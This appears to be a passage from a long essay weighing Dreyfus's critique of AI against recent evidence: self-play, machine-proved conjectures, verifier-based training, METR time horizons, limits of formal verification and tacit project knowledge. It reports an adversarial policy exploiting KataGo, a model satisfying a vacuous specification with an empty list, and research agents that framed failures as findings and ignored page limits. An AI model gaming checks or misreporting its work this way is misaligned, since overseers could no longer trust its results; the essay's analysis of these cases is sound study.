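The learned evaluation resembles a master's judgment and is usually better, but it can fail where no master would. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that uses AlphaZero's methods. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring. A human master would have seen the danger, but KataGo didn't respond until it was too late. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo with it himself.

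Even so, AlphaZero seriously weakens one of Dreyfus's arguments. He inferred what pruning a search requires from how people do it. AlphaZero prunes well with no childhood, no body and no knowledge of anything but the game. Either pruning was never a nonformal ability, or a machine can acquire a nonformal ability by practice. In both cases, the fact that people rely on embodied experience to do a task does not show that the task requires it. The embodiment argument often relies on the same inference.

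A defender can answer that AlphaZero got more frequent and clearer feedback in training than people usually get on their judgments. Each of its 44 million training games in chess ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and the rules determined which.

### Proofs

Mathematics took longer. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, after searching for about eight days. Few similar results followed for a long time. Then language models learned to write proofs, and in the autumn of 2026 they solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

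Many of these proofs exist in Lean, a language explicit enough for a program to check whether each step follows from earlier ones. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the proof was in Lean a day later. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. People had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

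On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, again with Lean versions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, can be stated using two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries together, and adds up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum with the signs of some products reversed, which allows a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs establish that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications it needs outgrows every polynomial in the table's size.

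Dreyfus had pointed to the lack of any interesting theorem proved by a machine as a sign of trouble, but machines have now proved some. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. His position survives in one respect, because mathematicians posed these conjectures and decided that they mattered long before any machine worked on them. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind.

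### Why checking matters more than size

Language models got much of their skill at mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. A common version for tasks whose answers can be checked works like this.

1. The developers collect problems that come with an automatic check, such as a sum with a known answer, a theorem to prove in Lean, or a program that must pass certain tests.
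2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. The checker gives each attempt a score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training procedure compares each score with the average for that problem. It adjusts the model's numerical settings so that attempts like the better ones become more likely and attempts like the worse ones less likely.
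5. The cycle starts again, often with harder problems as the model improves.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This training can therefore improve a model only on kinds of problems that it can already solve at least occasionally.

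Nobody tells the model which facts are relevant or gives it rules of thumb for finding them. Training reinforces the ways of choosing a next step that tend to lead to attempts that pass the checker, much as self-play reinforces moves that tend to lead to wins. But this method needs only a checker, whereas AlphaZero's kind of self-play needs a game with fixed moves and an opponent.

The size of the domain matters much less than whether a program can check the result. Mathematics is far harder to search exhaustively than Go, because a prover can use any known theorem or invent a new definition at each step, and a proof can be any length. Yet a computer can check a finished proof mechanically, however hard it was to find, so a model can attempt millions of problems and get a reliable verdict on each. A letter of condolence may be only half a page long, but no program can reliably check whether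 it suits a particular widow.

So a verifiable task isn't always a formal one. In a formal domain, the rules supply the check, but people can also add a check to work that isn't formal, as when programmers write tests for software that hospital nurses will use. Training can then make a model very good at passing those tests, but anything they don't measure, such as whether nurses can find the right button in a hurry, improves only if it happens to correlate with passing them.

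AI has improved largely in areas where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### Where the advantage thins

The best-known measure of that progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the time people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve gives a model's chance of success as roughly 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where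 t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

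METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were barely easier for the systems than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

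A 27-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do half of all tasks that take people 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. If METR's curve applied directly to this work, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete well over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

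In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that for an 80 percent success rate, horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He compared the companies' figures with estimates inferred from a separate index of capability, not with METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the direction agrees with OpenAI's figures. The gap can't be only between coding and other work, because some of the work the agents failed at was coding, inside a company whose engineers know things about it that no benchmark includes.

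METR also tested models on tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They appear to lag on hard-to-score tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues found that they were improving at those too.

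Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. It is hard to know whether the gap is growing, because there are few results for open-ended tasks. Automatic scoring makes it easy to measure performance on verifiable tasks hundreds of times, but each open-ended result takes an expert hours or days.

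One popular task in AI research is to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The task can be scored by timing the run, and agents have beaten the human baseline at it. METR (2026) relied heavily on a version of this task when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but it still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

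The most detailed evidence on open-ended work comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan all co-wrote it, so it is not independent support for their view. The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write up the results, with 3,000 dollars for model use, further credits for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

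The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors took, then tested them on small data sets they had put together by hand or generated artificially. When an idea failed such a test, they presented the failure as a substantial finding. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, though both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

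A failure to see what was relevant doesn't quite explain all of this. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers' written feedback included many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, when they needed to start again with a better experiment. They also ignored explicit instructions about page limits and about how long to spend exploring. A page limit is a fully formal requirement, so missing it isn't evidence that the agents lacked background. The decision to abandon a line of work is a better case for Dreyfus, because there is no rule for how disappointing the results must be before giving up.

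The sample was only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They used graders of this kind because ordinary peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The team also repeated one experiment with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

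Those models date from the summer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks taken from Epoch AI's actual work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the two in the title lead its general index of AI capabilities.

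## Are programs and networks formal systems?

Language models have improved fastest at programming and mathematics, and a program looks as formal as anything people make. The philosopher John Haugeland, who had studied under Dreyfus, gave a definition in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) that can test this impression. He defined a formal system as a game in which players manipulate tokens according to rules. The game must be digital, so that players can always tell what type a token is and where it stands, with no in-between cases. It must also be finitely playable. The Open University's *Formal systems* explains that, in any position, a player with limited powers must be able to work out whether each possible move is legal, and either find a legal move or be certain that there isn't one.

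In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) gives peg solitaire as an example of a formal system. A player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg it jumped. Nothing outside the board, such as a fire in the building, affects which jumps are legal. He contrasts this with politics and courtship, where almost anything might matter. A formal system also stays the same whatever it is made of. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, recalls Haugeland's example of chess played with 32 radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops, which would still be chess. Billiards is different because the size and texture of the balls affect the play.

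Haugeland called a computer an automatic formal system, and a running program largely fits the description. Its tokens are bits, and the machine treats each one as either 0 or 1. The program and the processor's instructions determine what each step does to the bits, and the same program can give the same output on very different chips. The fit is imperfect because a real machine can run out of memory, which the program's rules may not cover. Most programs also take input from a person, a sensor or another computer while they run, and the rules don't determine what that input will be.

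### Explicit rules and unanswerable questions

Even when all the rules are explicit, it can be impossible to work out in advance what a program will do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a method were written as a program, H. One could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H cannot exist. In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof that the same is true of every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no general method can determine whether a program will ever output a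 negative number.

These proofs assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could run it until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this rarely helps.

People can still prove things about particular programs, and often do. So in Dreyfus's terms, software is at best complex-formal, like theorem proving where no mechanical procedure exists. That would not protect anyone from a capable AI, since machines now do very well in complex-formal domains. The more important question is whether the program itself contains everything that matters about it.

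### The moon over Thule

On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not allowed for. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the Canadian air marshal in command needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) lists some of the reasons officers had for doubting it: international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Khrushchev's location was not an input to the radar system, but the people judging the warning could see that it mattered.

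Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked whether proving the warning system correct would have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy a specification, which is a formal description of what the program should achieve. Both the program and the specification are written in terms of a model of the world that includes some things and leaves out the rest. The designers' model of what radar echoes meant left out the moon. A specification written in terms of that model would have left it out too, so the proof would have succeeded without preventing the false alarm.

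The word "correct" therefore covers three relations:

- **Program to specification:** whether the program does what the specification requires.
- **Specification to model:** whether the specification requires what people wanted, in the terms that the model provides.
- **Model to world:** whether the model includes what matters in the world.

A proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification. Smith thought calling this "correctness" was misleading at best, and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

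He illustrated the gap between a specification and what people want with a program for factoring numbers. The specification requires two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. A programmer proves that the program satisfies it, enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then adds that neither answer may be 1, but −1 and −14 would still satisfy the specification. Ordinary arithmetic can express everything the programmer wants, so the fault is in what he specified, not in the model.

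The gap between model and world is harder to close. Smith imagined ordering a refrigerator under a contract precise enough to guarantee that the buyer would be happy with whatever arrived. The contract might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, less than 200 watts of power and half a cubic metre of space. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, and so could a machine that fired projectiles whenever someone opened the door. The manufacturer would also not be at fault if the temperature rose because the customer had put a working toaster inside. Smith concluded that a specification always relies on common sense to fill in what it leaves unstated, much as Dreyfus had argued about the background. Mathematics largely avoids this problem because it studies abstract structures, which helps explain why machines could prove long-standing conjectures without knowing much about anything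 else.

### An account nobody had used

Suppose a company's database records an identifier and a last login date for each account. A programmer writes a function that deletes every account whose last login was at least 365 days ago. According to the specification, an account should remain if and only if it was there before and its last login was less than 365 days ago, and the function should not change the remaining accounts.

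A short proof by induction shows that the function handles every account correctly, however many there are. Before it has processed any accounts, it has made no errors. If it has handled the first k accounts correctly, it will also handle the next one correctly, because it uses the specification's own test to decide whether to delete or keep that account.

The function deletes the records of one customer who last logged in 400 days ago. She is suing the company, and its lawyers have placed those records under a legal hold, which forbids anyone from destroying them until the case is over.

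The program meets its specification, which requires it to delete any account unused for 400 days. The specification also expresses what the managers asked for as well as identifiers and dates allow. The failure is in how the model represents the world, because nothing in the model distinguishes a customer who is suing the company from one who has lost interest.

If the database had recorded legal holds and the specification had ignored them, the specification would have been at fault. If the specification had protected accounts under legal hold but the function had deleted them anyway, the program would have been at fault, and the attempt to prove it correct would have failed.

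The company could add a column for legal holds, but somebody in the legal department would have to fill it in. The last login date is also a poor measure of use, since a customer may pay every month for a service that runs without her logging in. The lawyers' letter may be on the company's own servers, where an AI agent could read it. But the agent would first have to look for it, and nothing in the function, the specification or the proof indicates that such a letter exists.

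### What a proof is worth

People who defend formal verification mostly accept that a proof cannot show that the model is accurate. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) replied to Smith and agreed that failures like the one at Thule deserve concern. He added that people had discovered some of the subtler causes of failure only through experience.

Defenders argue that a proof covers every input within its scope, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Writing a specification also forces people to state their assumptions, and Smith agreed that this exposes many mistakes. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a campaign to verify code that comes with the programming language Rust. The campaign found no new memory-safety flaws, but it did find missing safety warnings and documentation that misdescribed what functions do.

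Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, put more weight on the limits. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that unsafe requirements cause almost all accidents involving software. This may partly be because engineers test the software in aircraft and medical devices so thoroughly that most of the remaining errors are in the requirements. Even so, proving that software meets its requirements would prevent few of those accidents.

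Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the failures that remain after verification. They examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps data consistent across several computers. They read the code and deliberately disrupted network traffic and disk operations, and found 16 bugs:

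| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified program to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 mistakes in the corresponding parts. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. They explained the result by pointing out that a verified part can fail only if the program contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide it.

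IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that discarded duplicates, and the program still passed verification. They counted the omission as a specification bug, but the developers replied that they had known about it and did not consider it a bug. No proof could settle the disagreement, because it was about what the specification should require.

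*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found a similar pattern in a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. All the known bugs were in the specifications or in code the developers trusted without proof, and there were far fewer than in ordinary compilers.

The pattern also appears in verified code written by AI. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent attacked the code without being told that it was verified. Over more than 105 million runs on mostly malformed input, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

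One bug was in the part that opens archive files, which nobody had verified. It used the content size listed in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The other was in the runtime, the software on which every Lean program runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, but the machine's arithmetic starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, then let the program write far more. The proofs had relied on the runtime working correctly. This gap between model and world was in software, which other programmers could have specified and verified too.

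Proof checkers are also programs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could trick Lean into accepting a proof of any statement until the developers fixed the fault in July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more faults of this general kind, which people found with AI and have since fixed. The checker's core has a precise job, so any failure is unambiguous.

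### When AI writes the specification

AI now does much of the proving, though getting the specification right is still difficult. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a coding agent proved all 217 intermediate theorems it attempted about the safety of Rust's libraries. These proofs are among the hardest in software verification.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a specification for a function that should sort a list of numbers and remove duplicates. The specification requires the result to be in order, and to contain a number exactly when that number is in the input and occurs once in the result. A language model wrote a function that always returned an empty list. This function satisfied the specification because an empty list is in order, and it meets the second requirement because no number is in it or occurs in it once.

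A high rate of successful verification can therefore be weak evidence that programs are correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method for generating verified programs. On one set of simple exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no clause stating what the result should be. The verifier had mostly checked that they were well formed and would finish. The method had not asked for such a clause, so this is a fault in how people report verification and does not show that the model writes poor specifications. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which tied every proof to a separate specification, but 11 to 15 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

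*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) studied more realistic work, using 500 problems that people had reported in open-source Python software. Claude Opus 4.8's fixes passed hidden tests for 85.0 percent of them. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which its fixes failed and the human programmers' fixes did not, and only 58.2 percent of the problems still counted as solved. The model's score on the hidden tests did not improve when it wrote a formal specification and verified its work against it. Giving it a correct specification raised that score to 95.1 percent.

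Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the score only to 88.2 percent. The rest seems to have come from learning what the maintainers wanted. The AI that prepared the correct specifications had seen the human fix and the hidden tests, while the agent had only the bug report and the code. A specification in structured English raised the score to 97.8 percent, so the formal notation does not explain the gain. The notation did help with checking the work. When auditors looked for further errors, the success rate with English specifications fell by about 18 percentage points, whereas formal verification lowered the rate with formal specifications by less than one point.

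When Opus had to write specifications from the bug reports, 56 percent of them passed an audit. Most of those that failed described part of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. The auditors were language models, so the exact rate is uncertain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing, including their own pipeline, can guarantee that a specification matches what people intended in ordinary language.

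### What a network adds

Much of a network is as formal as the programs that run on it. A protocol defines what counts as a valid message and how a machine should respond. Designers can't control how other people's machines behave, but they can often allow for the possibilities. Chapar, for example, used algorithms that depend on a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. The developers could fix this by assuming that messages may arrive twice or not at all and proving that the system still works.

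Changes that people make on purpose are harder to allow for. The rules of chess stay the same throughout a game, but an administrator can replace a computer or revoke someone's access at any time, for reasons recorded nowhere in the network. Of the 555 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues sampled from the four unverified systems, 160 were in the tools people used to manage those systems. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) presents a way to check a distributed system's software as it changes, by modeling the changed parts in more detail than the rest. The method found six severe bugs in ZooKeeper, a service that helps other systems coordinate. It can show that a change breaks a stated requirement, but not whether the people who depend on the system would want the change.

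Users also give the same data different meanings. Smith described an operator who loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer in the American defence system. That computer then happened to take over from the faulty main one, and for some tense moments people mistook the simulation for a real attack. The tape was supposed to look like an attack, so its data could be flawless without showing that it was a drill. It was a drill only because somebody had made it for training. Smith also observed that telephone companies can model their lines and how much people use them, but not what people say to each other.

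Running a program is therefore formal, and so are the questions of whether it satisfies a given specification and whether a protocol works under stated assumptions. Matching orders on a financial exchange is also formal, as is any goal that can be defined entirely by what a machine does, such as finding an input that crashes a program. The agent that attacked lean-zip had such a goal, and did not need to know who used the software or why. But what a record stands for, what users want from a program and whether it is safe to change a live system all depend on people's purposes and practices. For those questions, software and networks belong to a sub-world, and the claim that digital environments are formal is false. Some of the relevant facts are in files that an agent could open, but others are only in people's heads, as the computer scientist Peter Naur argued about programmers' understanding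 of their own code.

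## What must an AI agent know that a codebase does not say?

The main example in Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) is a compiler that one group of programmers wrote and that worked very well. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. They were highly motivated and had the full annotated program, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. The advice proved essential. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that made no use of facilities already built into the compiler, even though the documentation discussed them at length. Members of the first group saw the problem instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure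 was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with a theory of their program know which part of it corresponds to which activity in the world, why each part is as it is, and how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could reduce this sense of resemblance to rules, just as nobody can write down criteria for recognising a face or a tune. He wrote that the decision that a part of the world is relevant to a program "can only be made by someone who understands the whole world", even though most of the world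 is irrelevant to it. Dreyfus had similarly argued that business and the theatre make sense only to people who are already familiar with everyday life.

Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers keep running it for years. He thought that recovering the theory from documentation alone was strictly impossible, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

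His evidence supports a weaker claim. He described two cases, the compiler and a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, whose most experienced programmers could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The cases show that good documents were not enough, but not that the missing knowledge was impossible to express. The compiler's original developers could put each point into words as soon as they saw a bad proposal. The documentation even described the facilities, but the second group did not see that they applied to their problem.

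Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defined implicit context in a keynote address, *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), as knowledge that someone could in principle infer from other information. One of her examples is a program that measures wafers in a semiconductor factory. Its developer changed some data that the program collected for its own use, and other teams complained because they depended on the data. Nobody had published it, but a search of the other teams' software might have revealed the dependence.

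Tacit context is undocumented, and people are often not aware of having it. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The room gave the company less control than expected, because experienced operators had been using new smells and changes in sound to anticipate trouble as they walked through the plant. In software, tacit context is largely the reasons behind decisions. Shaw reports that researchers at a 2026 conference on software architecture had used AI to recover the design of programs from their code. They mostly succeeded in identifying the modules and how they interact, but mostly failed to recover the ideas that had led to that structure.

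An AI agent can find implicit context by looking in the right place, but for tacit context it usually has to ask someone.

### Two rules that nobody wrote down

Agents do much worse inside specialised projects than on general programming tests. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using KoCo-Bench, a set of tasks from 25 real projects. In each task, an agent writes part of a program, which is then tested to see whether it works. OpenHands, an open-source agent running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, completed 19.1 percent of the tasks.

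To check whether the agent had simply failed to find the code it needed, the researchers gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depended on. Its success rate rose by about a fifth, to roughly 23 percent. They then had the agent explore the project, summarise what it learned about that code, and work with both the summaries and the code. This brought a relative gain of only 4.8 percent.

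In one task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a retrieval engine, which finds passages that a language model can use to answer a question. The agent had all the necessary code and the summaries. Its function ran without an error but failed every test, because it broke two rules that the project's developers had not stated anywhere.

One rule in this project was that passages must go into the same standard template as questions before the engine compares them. The engine turns each question and passage into a list of numbers and looks for lists that are close together, which works properly only if both went through the same template. The agent left that step out for the passages. Nothing crashes as a result, but the engine finds worse passages.

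The other rule was that language models had to be registered in a shared directory. The agent's function passed its model directly to the engine, which was all the engine needed, but did not register it. The parts of the program that break down questions and put together answers look up their model in the directory, so they used a default model instead and produced incorrect results, again without an error.

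Jiang and colleagues identified three properties of what they call tacit knowledge. It stays hidden until someone working on the code makes a mistake. It is spread across parts of a program that depend on each other, so a programmer who reads only the function will not find the rule about the directory. And an agent that lacks it does not realise it is missing. In this task, the agent never looked for information about either rule, and its written reasoning showed no doubt.

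This is a form of the relevance problem that researchers can measure. The agent could open any file in the project, and it could have discovered the rule about the directory by checking which other parts of the program used a language model and where they got it. But it had no more reason to check that than countless other things. Dreyfus's horse-race program had the same problem, because it had to either check facts forever or leave out one that mattered. A codebase, however, is finite and comes with tests, so researchers can give an agent the facts it did not look for and count how many more tasks it completes.

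### Practice inside the codebase

Jiang and colleagues did this with notes that the agent made while practising:

1. Their system takes existing functions from the project, removes their contents and asks the agent to write them again from a description. It never uses the functions that will appear in the evaluation.
2. The system runs the new and original versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds to correct its work, and if it still fails, it sees the original code.
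3. The agent turns its mistakes into short notes. Each note records a lesson, when it applies, the evidence for it and how reliable it seems.
4. The system attaches each note to the function it came from. It also copies the note to functions that call that one or exchange data with it, if a language model judges it relevant there.
5. When the agent later searches for, reads or edits one of these functions, the notes appear alongside the code without the agent having to ask for them.

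The researchers also tried leaving out parts of the method:

| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The project alone | 19.1% |
| Notes made by reading the code, without practice | 27.5% |
| Notes from practice, retrieved by a similarity search | 28.2% |
| Notes from practice, shown automatically | 32.1% |

These percentages fit a set of 131 tasks, which would make the numbers completed 25, 36, 37 and 42. Practice therefore accounted for about six tasks and showing the notes automatically for about five, which are small differences. Notes made only by reading the code accounted for eleven of the seventeen extra successes, so Jiang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that direct analysis of source code cannot recover such knowledge. The earlier summaries may have helped so little partly because the agent received them all at once instead of when it reached the relevant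 code.

The benefit also varied greatly between models. The full method raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 16.0 to 42.8 percent, but that of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus only from 26.0 to 27.5 percent. GPT-5.5 started below DeepSeek-V3.2 and finished well above it, which suggests that missing knowledge had been limiting an otherwise capable model. Two engineers examined a sample of 75 notes and classed about a third as rules specific to the project's purpose. Most of the rest were about how to call particular functions, what must be true of their inputs, and how to handle errors.

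Jiang and colleagues never consult a developer in their method, so whatever the agent learned must have been recoverable from the code and from running it. This is evidence against their claim that this knowledge exists only in developers' minds. Both rules in the retrieval task were implicit context, in Shaw's terms, and left traces in the project, one in the code that prepares questions and the other in the code that reads the directory.

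The experiment is limited evidence about whether software is formal, because all the facts that decided its tasks were inside the environment. Someone who thinks software is formal could compare the agent to a chess program that overlooks a good move. Practice in the codebase would not have revealed a lawyer's instruction to keep a customer's records, unless the instruction had left some trace there. An argument that software is not formal therefore has to rely on facts the codebase does not record.

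Jiang and colleagues also did not test how often human programmers new to these projects would break the same rules. Naur's second group overlooked facilities that its documents described, so people make this mistake too. It is a separate question whether an agent's ability to learn from practice without a body counts against Dreyfus.

### Instructions for agents

Many developers now try to write down what an agent needs to know, such as build commands, coding conventions and design notes, in a file usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Some agents load this file at the start of every session. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, looked at 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found such files in nearly half.

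The evidence that these files help is weak. Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues tested them in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) and found, as Gholinejad reports, that they did not generally help agents complete more tasks and raised the cost of running the models by about a fifth. Agents followed the instructions in the files, but overviews of the project did not help. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that the files are useful for specifying unusual coding practices.

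In July 2026, Prakhar Khatri, an independent researcher, ran a more controlled comparison for the paper *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* Khatri tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 tasks from three Python projects. The agents had no context file in some runs, the full file in others, and in the rest a set of topic pages they could consult when they chose. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs without a file and 55.6 percent with either the full file or the topic pages. Codex passed 58.8 percent without a file, 56.9 percent with the full file and 52.9 percent with the topic pages.

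The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Khatri calculated that it would have missed even a 30-percentage-point difference more than 40% of the time. The files did change how Claude Code worked in one project, whose file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. The agent ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per task without the file, 2.4 times with it, and 1.7 times with the topic pages. It also finished about a quarter sooner with either the file or the topic pages.

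Khatri then looked at runs that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not facts. In one run, the agent built an entire optimisation but introduced a bug. Another required close reasoning about data types. No plausible note about the project would have prevented either failure.

The other two examples are less clear. In one, the agent had to keep a program's login credentials from expiring. The tests required the program to renew them before they expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. Yet Claude Code passed the same task in two of three attempts with no context file, so it could write the required code. A sentence telling it when to renew the credentials might have been enough. In the last example, the agent knew of a restriction but applied it wrongly. Khatri describes the gap as one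 of "exact behavioral specification", which could mean that the agent did not know exactly what the developers wanted.

Khatri also reran two of these tasks, and the context file never turned a failure into a pass. But the reruns used the project's existing file, and nobody had checked whether it contained the fact the agent needed. Khatri acknowledges that a note written for the particular task might help.

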